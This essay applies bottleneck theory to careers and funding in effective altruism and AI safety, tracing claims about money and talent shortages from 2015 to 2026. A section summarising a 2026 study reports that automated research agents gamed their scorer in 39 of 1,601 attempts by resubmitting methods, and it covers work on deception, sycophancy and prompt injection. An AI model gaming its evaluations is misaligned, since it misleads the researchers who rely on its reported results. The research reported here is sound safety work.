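These figures come from a simulated line with very erratic processing times. Parts arrived only every 1.25 seconds on average, so every machine could keep up over the whole run. The supply of parts therefore limited total output, and the moving bottleneck was whichever machine was causing delays at a given moment. The simulation shows how often the source of delay can move even when one machine is plainly the slowest, but it does not prove that the constraint on a year's output moves every few seconds.

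The method also gives a rough forecast of how much an improvement will help. In an example from AllAboutLean's *Mathematically Accurate Bottleneck Detection 2*, a process is the bottleneck 80 per cent of the time, so making it one second faster shortens the average gap between finished parts by 0.8 seconds. In the system Roser tested, such forecasts held until the improved process was no longer the main bottleneck.

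It is harder to establish whether shifting is "the norm", because Roser and Goldratt both appeal to experience on that point, and each had a method to promote. *A Quantitative Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods in Manufacturing Systems* (Roser, 2015) reports that most methods of finding bottlenecks ignore shifts, so a factory that uses one of them could easily miss the movement. *Bottleneck Detection in High-variety Make-to-Order Shops with Complex Routings* (Thurer and Roser, 2021) found in a simulation that looking for the busiest station gave the best performance, but that the station identified this way changed too often. Thurer and Roser judged the active period method the better overall choice for practice.

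Roser also told a reader that well-run production lines usually have stations of similar capacity, which is why their bottlenecks shift so much. The same would be true of any organisation that relieves its bottlenecks successfully. With one new mentor, the hypothetical organisation can mentor six projects and review six, so a single illness among the mentors or reviewers determines whether mentoring or reviewing is the constraint that year.

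### Looking again

Defenders of Goldratt can reply that his fifth step already tells managers to look for the bottleneck again. One reader of Roser's article made this point and added that a bottleneck may shift sometimes but not constantly. Another suggested leaving spare capacity at all the other steps, so that the bottleneck stays where managers expect it. In response to a similar suggestion, Roser said that artificially keeping the bottleneck in one place usually creates waste elsewhere.

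The fifth step, looking again for the bottleneck, works well for a factory that can move a worker to another machine the same afternoon. It works less well for somebody choosing a doctorate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that a field's bottleneck will move. The chance that it is still in the same place is about 99.6 per cent after a week, 64 per cent after two years and 33 per cent after five. A new graduate who looked again after five years could find that the field needs something else, but would already have spent those years training for the old bottleneck.

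Research agendas have the same difficulty. A laboratory that has hired specialists, bought equipment and promised a funder three years of work on one problem can check every month whether that problem still matters most, but it may be unable to change course much if the problem no longer does.

The lead time of a project is the delay between deciding to relieve a constraint and the relief taking effect. When the lead time is long, the decision should rest on what the field will need later, and today's bottleneck is evidence about that need. A wrong forecast does less harm if people learn skills that transfer to other jobs, or if they train in stages and can change course between them. Goldratt's second and third steps also help, because a change such as freeing a senior researcher from budget forms takes effect within days and is easy to undo.

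The bottleneck rule still works when constraints last for decades. If a country lacks engineers for a generation, a student who trains for five years will still find plenty of work. The fifth step requires someone to keep measuring the shortage, and a small field may have nobody assigned to do that.

### The operations shortage of 2018

In one well-documented case, effective altruism's needs changed after a public call named a bottleneck. Todd and Duda (2018) argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that operations management was among the most valuable work available in the effective altruism and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) communities. They were writing for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. Operations staff handle things like budgets, recruitment, payroll, offices and events so that their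 colleagues can concentrate on research or other core work.

The claim rested largely on a 2017 survey of leaders of effective altruism organisations and on advice from 12 people who had worked in operations. Judging by the survey results in the current version of 80,000 Hours' article *Operations management*, operations was a serious need but not the greatest one. Operations and machine-learning expertise each scored 23 when the survey combined leaders' views of their own organisations and of the movement as a whole. Policy experts scored 29, and general researchers and managers scored 33 each.

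The survey also asked leaders how much a recent hire was worth to them over three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one, but these figures covered all kinds of staff, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers about operations staff. One valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior hire at $5 million, though 80,000 Hours warned that such numbers were "highly approximate". They were also values for individual hires, with no estimate of how many people it would take to close the gap.

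80,000 Hours repeated the message on its podcast the same year. An interview with Tanya Singh, who worked in operations at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covered the article's arguments. In another, Tara Mac Aulay of the Centre for Effective Altruism discussed what 80,000 Hours had got wrong in the article.

By early 2022, 80,000 Hours had added a note to the top of the article saying it was somewhat out of date. 80,000 Hours reported that the article and other efforts had interested more people in the community in operations, and that organisations seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the community. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer positions were open, and those that did open attracted more competition. 80,000 Hours concluded that the need for more people was "somewhat less" than in 2018, though it expected some need to persist as the community grew. It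 had also dropped operations from its priority paths, the careers it recommended most strongly.

The article may thus have helped make its own advice less urgent. We don't know how much it helped, because 80,000 Hours did not report how many people changed career after reading it, and easier hiring from outside the community would have reduced the shortage anyway. The note describes a smaller shortage, with no claim that qualified people were going without work, so it does not establish an overshoot like the one with 60 trainees.

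Around the time of the note, people who hired for these jobs disagreed about whether it was right. Someone working in policy had spoken to senior staff at three or more organisations and thought the shortage was worse than ever. A person who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) agreed that the need was urgent and could think of more than ten organisations or projects that had recently reported trouble finding operations staff. They thought the situation had changed mainly over the previous year, as established organisations grew and new ones started.

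Another manager, who had recruited operations staff both before and after the article, had never noticed a shortage. One post in about 2018 attracted more than 50 applications that seemed worth looking at, and by 2022 such posts regularly attracted more than 100. The number of highly skilled candidates grew from two or three per round to about ten. The manager cautioned that these figures came from two different organisations, and that both hired remote staff, which widened the pool. After reading the other replies, the manager accepted that many organisations were struggling. Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "operations", which covered everyone from a helpful intern to a chief operating officer.

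80,000 Hours replied that the shortage might have eased by early 2020 and then worsened again. It wanted to run another survey, but said there was only "some chance" of doing so within a year. One reason it gave for removing operations from the priority paths was that the list already included working at effective altruism organisations, which covers operations. The removal is therefore poor evidence that the shortage had ended.

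In the current article, 80,000 Hours has replaced the note about falling need with an explanation that growth in funding during 2021 and 2022 created a need for more operations staff to run and expand projects. That growth was unrelated to how many people had answered the call in 2018.

A reader who began two years of preparation in 2018 would have finished in 2020, when employers seem to have found jobs easier to fill. A reader put off by the note would have missed the demand that returned a year or two later. 80,000 Hours looked again, as Goldratt's fifth step recommends, and corrected its advice more than once. But the correction about falling need was still at the top of the page when several employers already thought the need had risen.

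The risk was smaller than it would have been for a narrower skill. 80,000 Hours points out that nearly every organisation needs operations staff, so disappointed candidates could find other operations work fairly easily. But it also warns that moving from operations into research normally doesn't work, so they could not count on switching if researchers became the next shortage.

### Ten alignment failures that AI systems learned to reduce

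Technical research can change faster than a job market. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over work that had depended on human researchers' time. It covered ten kinds of bad model behaviour that public tests could already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests.

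For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and looked at the scores before trying again. Agents could see what the others had tried. A separate program scored the results, and the agents never saw the test questions.

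The score combined three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and a method got zero unless it improved every one. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though their check could miss a drop of around ten percentage points.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Behaviour also improved in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

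Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The contest was far from even. The agents could learn from their scores and try again, whereas the humans had to submit an idea without seeing it run. This was a serious disadvantage because failing on one benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck will have inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and decline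 to treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment that gives better evidence of what human ideas now add. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so a shortage of human ideas does not seem to have been holding the agents back on failures with good benchmarks.

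### Does measurement become the next bottleneck?

If agents can try hundreds of fixes with little effort, the bottleneck may become a good description of what needs fixing and a test that detects it. This is an inference from several findings, and nobody has measured how much safety research would gain from another benchmark compared with another method.

People still did much of the measuring. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand, checking among other things that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure. They note that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark.

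Poor measurement also wasted the agents' effort. One team optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed only 2 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on another.

Gains seem to level off even with several benchmarks. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 in simulated conversations, where lower is safer. A middling method from the agents' search brought this down to 2.5, and the best method only to 2.1. On deception, the best method did no better than a middling one. The search may have already gained all it could from the benchmarks, in which case better benchmarks would help more than a longer search. But Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, and they point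 out that the small models or short training runs could equally have caused the limit.

In a 2026 experiment, automated researchers worked on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the key bottleneck for alignment research was moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals", which are the tests researchers use to judge a model.

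*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and may misjudge what good results imply. It also argues that in much alignment research, human approval does not guarantee that an answer is correct. If so, people may be unable to write reliable benchmarks for some of the most important problems, and the next bottleneck would not simply be a shortage of benchmarks.

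Other constraints could become the bottleneck first. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so testing each fix would require long, expensive runs. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Checking would take more work if an agent tried harder to hide its cheating.

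Measurement might not stay scarce for long. Chen and colleagues propose, among other projects, a system that would automatically build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. A researcher who can already design good tests has a strong case for doing so now, but the case for a student who would need four years to learn how depends on whether such a system works, and how soon.

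## Claims about money and people as the bottleneck, 2015 to 2026

The operations shortage was part of a longer argument among people in effective altruism and AI safety, who have disagreed since 2015 over whether they are short of money or people. The prevailing answer has changed more than once. Most of the claims came with a date, some evidence and some advice, so we can check how long each held and whether anyone had time to act on it.

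### The talent gap of 2015

In 2015 the movement's most distinctive career advice was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Benjamin Todd thought too many people were following it, and that November he argued for other kinds of work in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. A talent gap is a claimed shortage of people with the skills a field needs.

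Todd proposed testing whether a cause lacks a skill by asking if adding a paid worker who has it would produce much more progress than giving the cause that worker's salary in cash. This test compares the shadow price of a resource with its cost, and under it a cause can be short of both people and money. Todd suggested applying it by asking leaders how much money they would give up for a good hire. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research, the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year and two were in the millions.

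Todd argued that AI safety had funding available but too few people to use it. Two research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had won large academic grants and might not be able to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to fund safety research but thought too few people could do it. He argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. He also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted the research could make progress at all.

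He advised that fewer people should earn to give and more should train for research, policy and management. He expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy's giving would grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions.

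The second forecast was right. Open Philanthropy was giving $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017. The tenfold rise does not seem to have happened. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) reported only an impression that giving through several channels for smaller donors had more than doubled in five years. After its growth to 2017, Open Philanthropy held its spending steady for several years while it assessed past grants and built up its staff, and no other donor of its size appeared. Todd later wrote that between 2017 and 2019 he had thought the number of people might be catching up. The shortage may therefore have been easing in the years when he had expected it to grow.

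### The surplus of 2021

By July 2021 Todd thought that people were again clearly scarcer than money. He estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism. About $22.5 billion of this came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the total, and had about 7,400 active members. Todd called all these figures extremely rough.

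To illustrate the surplus, he compared the spending the money could sustain indefinitely with the cost of employing 30 per cent of the members at $100,000 each. The first two rows of the table give his rounded figures, and the third repeats the calculation without FTX.

| | Committed money | Yearly spending it could support | Cost of employing 30% of members | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
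| 2015 | $10 billion | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| 2021 without FTX | $33.5 billion | $670 million | $225 million | $445 million |

Todd (2021), in *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk given that October, argued that the movement should be more ambitious. He concluded that the scarce people were those who could think of good ways to spend large sums, run big projects and evaluate grants. He had therefore already identified the shortage of grantmakers that Muehlhauser described in 2026.

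80,000 Hours had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent, and that its founders could not sell a large part of their shares without crashing the price. FTX collapsed in November 2022, 16 months after the estimate, and the money was lost. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The best description of what followed in AI safety is one forum user's recollection from 2026. The user recalled that FTX's money had perhaps doubled the available funding, and that many people had left their jobs to start new organisations. When that money disappeared, funding fell back to its earlier level but many more people were doing the work, so applicants had to meet a much higher standard. The user guessed that maybe hundreds of people had made sacrifices to change careers and would regret it without FTX's money. This is one person's memory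 and includes no count of the people affected.

The tightening looks odd because the third row of the table still shows a surplus of $445 million a year. Facebook's share price also fell sharply in 2022, but halving the Good Ventures fortune as well would still leave a surplus of about $220 million. The likely explanation is that Todd's calculation is based on the total money donors hold, while organisations depend on what donors release each year. A foundation that spreads its giving over decades can hold billions while good applicants go unfunded. FTX's founders had been adding to the yearly funding, and their grantees had hired people expecting it to continue.

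### Asking for more funders while short of staff

Money and people were again hard to separate as bottlenecks by early 2025. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* listed several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding or was not fully funding. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to technical safety organisations, partly because it had struggled to hire staff for that area. Those organisations would have experienced a shortage of money caused partly by a shortage of people at the funder.

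In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called efforts to reduce the risks from AI "profoundly underfunded" and asked new philanthropists to enter the field. Yet Coefficient Giving was having trouble spending the money it already had. Its technical safety team tripled over about a year, and the team's grants grew by a similar proportion, from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had been missing good grants in 2024 because it had too few people to find them.

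The two claims are compatible because dollars from different donors are not interchangeable. For example, individuals can pay for political campaigns that foundations cannot fund. A charity with several donors is also safer if one of them leaves. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety opportunities it passes to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends from Good Ventures. It was therefore asking for independent donors, who may bring their own staff and judgement. A student who saw only the word "underfunded" could easily have decided to earn to give, but what one more small donor could give from a salary would hardly justify that choice unless the donor could find opportunities like the ones Coefficient Giving passes on.

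### The survey of February 2026

Four months later, many leaders in the field were saying that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees before its 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly, and the published summary reported broad agreement among attendees with this view.

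That finding about talent came from common themes in memos that attendees had written for the event, not from a survey question. Nobody reported how many memos included it. The survey questions covered the level of risk, when advanced AI would arrive and which areas deserved more resources. The answers to the last of these give some idea of which talent attendees had in mind. Asked to pick up to three areas for significantly more resources, respondents most often chose areas such as advocacy and policy. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

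Readers on the EA Forum also objected to the sample. One thought the invitees represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and added that the organisers had encouraged them to read memos by prominent figures before the poll. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos stood out, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Another reader named five groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five were decently represented.

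The claim about talent is probably biased in another way. Leaders of established organisations already have funding and notice the posts they cannot fill. Someone whose organisation closed for lack of money would be less likely to receive an invitation.

### What limits the supply of grantmakers?

In a post in May, Muehlhauser described a much narrower shortage. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had earlier named five organisations that could use more money, also wanted an explanation for it. In a comment on a similar post, he had asked why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for effective altruist charities.

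A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker had answered that plenty of young generalists applied, but that there was a shortage of people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others and work out a strategy. Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that, if this was true, job adverts should say so, because otherwise organisations would beg for people and then turn away thousands who had put effort into applying.

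Muehlhauser only partly agreed with his former colleague. His own team had hired four generalists around the end of their studies, who had moved large sums of money within 18 months. Another reader noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But the team could take on only a limited number of such hires before it needed more experienced managers.

Alexander then raised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to promising organisations. He argued that if this worked, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it didn't, the fund was doing harm. Muehlhauser answered that the fund responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend most of their time deciding what the field lacks and finding someone to start it, which takes far more hours per dollar. How many grantmakers a funder needs to give away a given sum therefore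 depends on what kind of grants it wants to make.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

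Hiring contributed, but Coefficient Giving also got more out of the staff it had, which is Goldratt's second step, exploiting the constraint. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Grants also became much larger, including one of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

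Coefficient Giving nonetheless says that staff time is still the main limit on its impact. This is consistent with its rising spending, because a $160 million grant takes nowhere near 160 times as much work as a $1 million grant, so a funder can give far more money without starting many more projects. Muehlhauser's complaint was largely about projects that did not yet exist. But the summer's figures do show that "one fewer grantmaker" need not leave tens of millions of dollars unspent, at least when a funder can simplify its approvals and give more to organisations it already trusts.

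### A bottleneck behind each bottleneck

Alexander's question can be repeated. Projects need money, giving out money takes grantmakers, and new grantmakers need experienced managers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, says that there is no well-developed route into the job and that applicants usually need both professional experience and a good knowledge of AI safety. It suggests that many people first take another job in the field. Most of those jobs depend on grants, so the chain is circular, because more grantmakers would help create the jobs in which later grantmakers learn.

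Another claimed bottleneck is a shortage of founders. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, most activities that could make advanced AI go better have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving started *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious initiatives. Searching for founders takes grantmakers' time, so the shortages of founders and grantmakers also worsen each other.

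In 2021, when money looked plentiful, people were tracing similar chains of bottlenecks. *How to turn money into AI safety?* assumed that talented people were available and asked why donors could not simply pay them. It answered that these people needed training, and then organisations to employ them. New organisations needed founders with a reputation, because funders had too little time to judge unknown ones. Neither funders nor research groups could grow quickly, because every new employee needed an experienced supervisor. The post concluded that organisations had to start growing well before they needed to be large.

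One reader took the chain a step further and said the real obstacle was that nobody understood the problem. Without that understanding, no one could write the textbook, design the training or divide the work among teams, and large amounts of money would mostly reward people for impressing funders. A second reader concluded instead that if nobody knows the right approach, funders should pay many people to explore different ones in parallel, which requires neither a textbook nor a common supervisor.

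Tracing one shortage back to another like this doesn't make the bottleneck rule useless, but it mixes two relationships. In the earlier example, mentors and reviewers were both inputs to this year's projects. Experienced managers, by contrast, help to produce the scarce input, grantmakers. Going back a step makes sense only if it relieves the shortage with fewer resources, or for longer, than working on the shortage directly.

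Relieving the link furthest back also takes longer, because lead times add up. Suppose a person needs four years to become a capable manager, then a year to hire and train three grantmakers. The extra grants begin in the sixth year, whereas removing an approval step produces extra grants this month. Working on the furthest link is a poor use of effort if the shortage at the front is likely to end first, even though that link may well be the most fundamental.

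### Money that has not arrived

Whether the shortage of grantmakers lasts depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that donations linked to the two companies could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both had gone public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the amount that depended on the two listings at $40 billion a year.

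Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. A few days later, Canelakes (2026) reviewed the resulting promises in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The company has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund and has announced no timetable for spending the money. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, and the company's matching contributions could add $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

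Little of this money can be spent soon. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to a year. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no minimum annual payout. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, said "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard" in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

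No one has reserved these sums for AI safety, either. But 3 per cent of Ransohoff's lower estimate would be $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, and thinks the field will need dozens of new grantmakers. Past hiring gives little reason to expect that the field will find enough of them. By a former employee's count, Coefficient Giving's staff for catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years.

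The money could also shrink before anyone spends it. At about $95 a share, the company's fund and the employee scheme were together worth $156 billion. Within days, the share price fell to $87.64 and the total to $144 billion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. A fall of that size would reduce the $144 billion to about $29 billion. One commenter on a draft reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

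Many companies pay for Anthropic's product, so the comparison with FTX is limited, but both cases involve depending on one volatile kind of asset. The head of one animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. Having several funders protects them less if all the funders own the same kind of asset, and Chen suspects that the field's older donors also have much of their wealth in AI. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter so much, since money might be worth far less after one, presumably because AI progress would have slowed.

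### How long the claims lasted

| Claim | Made in | What overtook it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are scarcer than money | November 2015 | The FTX collapse, after a possible easing in 2017–2019 | Up to 7 years |
| Money is plentiful and people who can spend it well are scarce | July 2021 | The FTX collapse in November 2022 | 16 months |
| AI safety needs more funders | October 2025 | Nothing yet, though Anthropic donors might | Over a year so far |
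| Talent is the binding constraint | February 2026 | Nothing yet | 9 months so far |
| Grantmakers are the bottleneck | May 2026 | Nothing yet; Coefficient Giving repeated it in September | At least 4 months |

*How to turn money into AI safety?* suggested that a newcomer would need two to five years in a training post to build convincing evidence of research skill. Someone who started a five-year doctorate after reading Todd's article in 2015 would have finished around the end of 2020, just as funding was again growing quickly. Someone who started a two-year course in July 2021 would have finished eight months after FTX collapsed. Someone who already had the skills and changed jobs within three months could have relied on the 2021 claim for more than a year.

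The 2015 claim probably lasted longest because it was broad. "Talent" covered researchers, managers, policy experts and others, and at least one of these was always scarce. The claim was therefore hard to disprove, but it gave readers little help in choosing between these roles.

Some of these claims contained errors from the start. Todd's description of AI safety in 2015 fits the evidence he had, but his forecast of a tenfold rise in donations was too high. His 2021 claim is harder to classify. Grantees could get money more easily for 16 months, so that part of the claim was right at first and later stopped being true. But the claim was partly wrong about what donors had committed even when Todd wrote it, because FTX's $16.5 billion depended on a fraud that was not yet public. He warned about the share price, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to discover the fraud.

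More careful research might have corrected the tenfold forecast, but only a plan that could survive a large fall in funding would have protected a student from the events of November 2022. The 2026 claim about grantmakers poses the same problem. Anyone who starts two years of preparation now will finish in late 2028, a year after the last of Anthropic's founders become free to sell. By then donors may have billions and nobody to advise them, or most of the money may have gone. Learning to judge people and plans would be useful in both cases, since a funder with less to give has to choose more carefully, but there would be far fewer jobs doing it if the money had gone.

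## Local constraints mistaken for global ones

Many claims about what AI safety lacks begin with someone describing their own organisation. These descriptions are often reliable, because a manager can see which jobs stay unfilled and which drafts wait for months. But the manager, or someone quoting them, makes a mistake if they treat what limits one team, subfield or step of research as the limit on reducing risk from AI.

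Suppose a team has enough computing power to run 6 safety tests of AI models a year. Reviewers at an AI company have time to assess 4 of them, and the company's engineers have time to build fixes for 2.

| System | Output | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The team | 6 tests a year | Computing power |
| The team and the reviewers | 4 assessed tests a year | Reviewers' time |
| The team and the whole company | 2 fixes a year | Engineers' time |

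If a donor doubles the team's computing power, the team runs 12 tests and can truthfully report that its output has doubled, but the company still makes 2 fixes. Rechecking the team leader's figures would not reveal the problem, because every row of the table is correct. To find it, someone has to ask what happens to a test after it leaves the team.

Drawing a wider boundary does not always lead to more useful advice, because the team leader cannot hire engineers for the company. But she could have asked the donor to pay for something else, such as someone to turn test results into fixes the engineers can add quickly.

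### Which senior people are missing?

Studies of hiring in AI safety find different shortages, depending on which organisations and jobs they cover. MATS found that technical organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* argues that a lack of senior managers and operations leaders is already holding back growth. It cites two surveys in which the hardest posts to fill included chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk.

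*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that information security seems to be a very important skill in AI companies. Job adverts avoid some of the problems of interviews, but they show only the jobs an employer has the money and managers to offer.

According to these findings, experience is scarce, but a good chief operating officer usually can't supervise an interpretability project. Leaders at the February summit said that talent is the binding constraint. A student who hears only that could start a research doctorate when the organisation she has in mind needs somebody to run its finances.

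Adding up local shortages can also mislead. If ten organisations each have two senior researchers and want a third, any one of them can fill its vacancy by hiring from another, so "hire a senior researcher" is good advice for each organisation individually. But a hire like that only moves the vacancy to the other organisation. The field gains only if the researcher comes from outside it or achieves more in the new job than in the old one.

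### What hiring managers can know

The MATS interviews are most useful for explaining how the shortage of supervisors affects hiring, which a count of vacancies could not show. An organisation with no time to train people hires only those who need little supervision. It also can't risk a bad hire, so it relies heavily on references from people it trusts, ideally ones who have worked with the candidate. So an organisation with money and plenty of applicants can still leave a post empty.

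MATS spoke to people at funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits and government bodies, so the finding draws on several parts of the field. But it chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, interviewed fewer people about governance, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also trains researchers, which doesn't make its findings wrong but may help explain why it asked how training programmes could prepare people better.

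A hiring manager can say with some authority that adding a supervisor would let her hire three juniors. Whether those juniors would reduce the risk from AI depends on what they would work on and who would use the results, and she may know little about either.

Technical organisations currently prefer people MATS calls Iterators, who quickly carry out experiments within an established line of research. But MATS itself suggests that training people who can set new research agendas may be worth more to the field. Employers mostly hire for the research they already do, so there are no vacancies for work on agendas that nobody has started.

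Most technical organisations in the study expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work. A reader who asked how well the 2024 edition's forecasts had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, but that its categories still seemed sound even though demand was shifting between them.

### How more applicants can mean less research

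Relieving a local constraint can make matters worse if it uses up the resource that limits the whole. Suppose a team has 200 senior hours a month. Supervising a project takes 20 hours and reading an application takes half an hour, and the same senior people do both. With a applications a month, the number of projects they can supervise is:

projects = (200 − 0.5a) ÷ 20

Reading 40 applications takes the team 20 hours and leaves enough time to supervise 9 projects. If a recruitment campaign then raises the number of applications to 200, reading them takes 100 hours and the team can supervise only 5. The campaign's organisers can report five times as many applicants, even though the team does little more than half as much research.

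The result depends heavily on the half-hour per application. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and it gives reading times of 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. At five minutes each, 200 applications take about 17 hours, and the hypothetical team can still supervise 9 projects.

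The first reading may therefore take much less time than the example suggests, but later stages take longer. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Nobody has published a count of the senior hours that organisations spend on hiring, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Reading faster also leads to worse decisions. Recruiters told the interviewers that some applicants had CVs that matched the advert suspiciously well but could not discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. If CVs are such a poor guide, it makes sense for a busy manager to trust a colleague's recommendation instead. But that shuts out people nobody in the field knows, some of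 whom may have experience the field lacks.

The professionals in these interviews had worked for 15 years on average. Some thought employers did not know how to judge experience from other industries. Most of the interviewees had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. Long experience in product management or government doesn't qualify someone to supervise technical research, though it might help with the shortage of senior managers.

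An employer's accounts don't include applicants' time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the successful candidate spends only four of those hours. *New talent is coming to AI safety* makes this calculation and adds that, even if 90 per cent of applications took hardly any effort, the rest would still take about 200 hours of serious work. An employer that looks only at its own costs could reasonably ask for a longer form, but the field loses the useful work that some applicants could have done in that time.

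### Selective fellowships and scarce mentors

A single programme's acceptance rate can exaggerate the field's shortage of places when people apply to several programmes. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. But suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places. Every programme accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, yet 300 people, or 30 per cent, get a place somewhere if nobody takes two.

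Rejected applicants often try again. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that almost all of them invited people to reapply. The invitation adds no work for a programme when it sends the letter, but it increases the number of applications in the next round.

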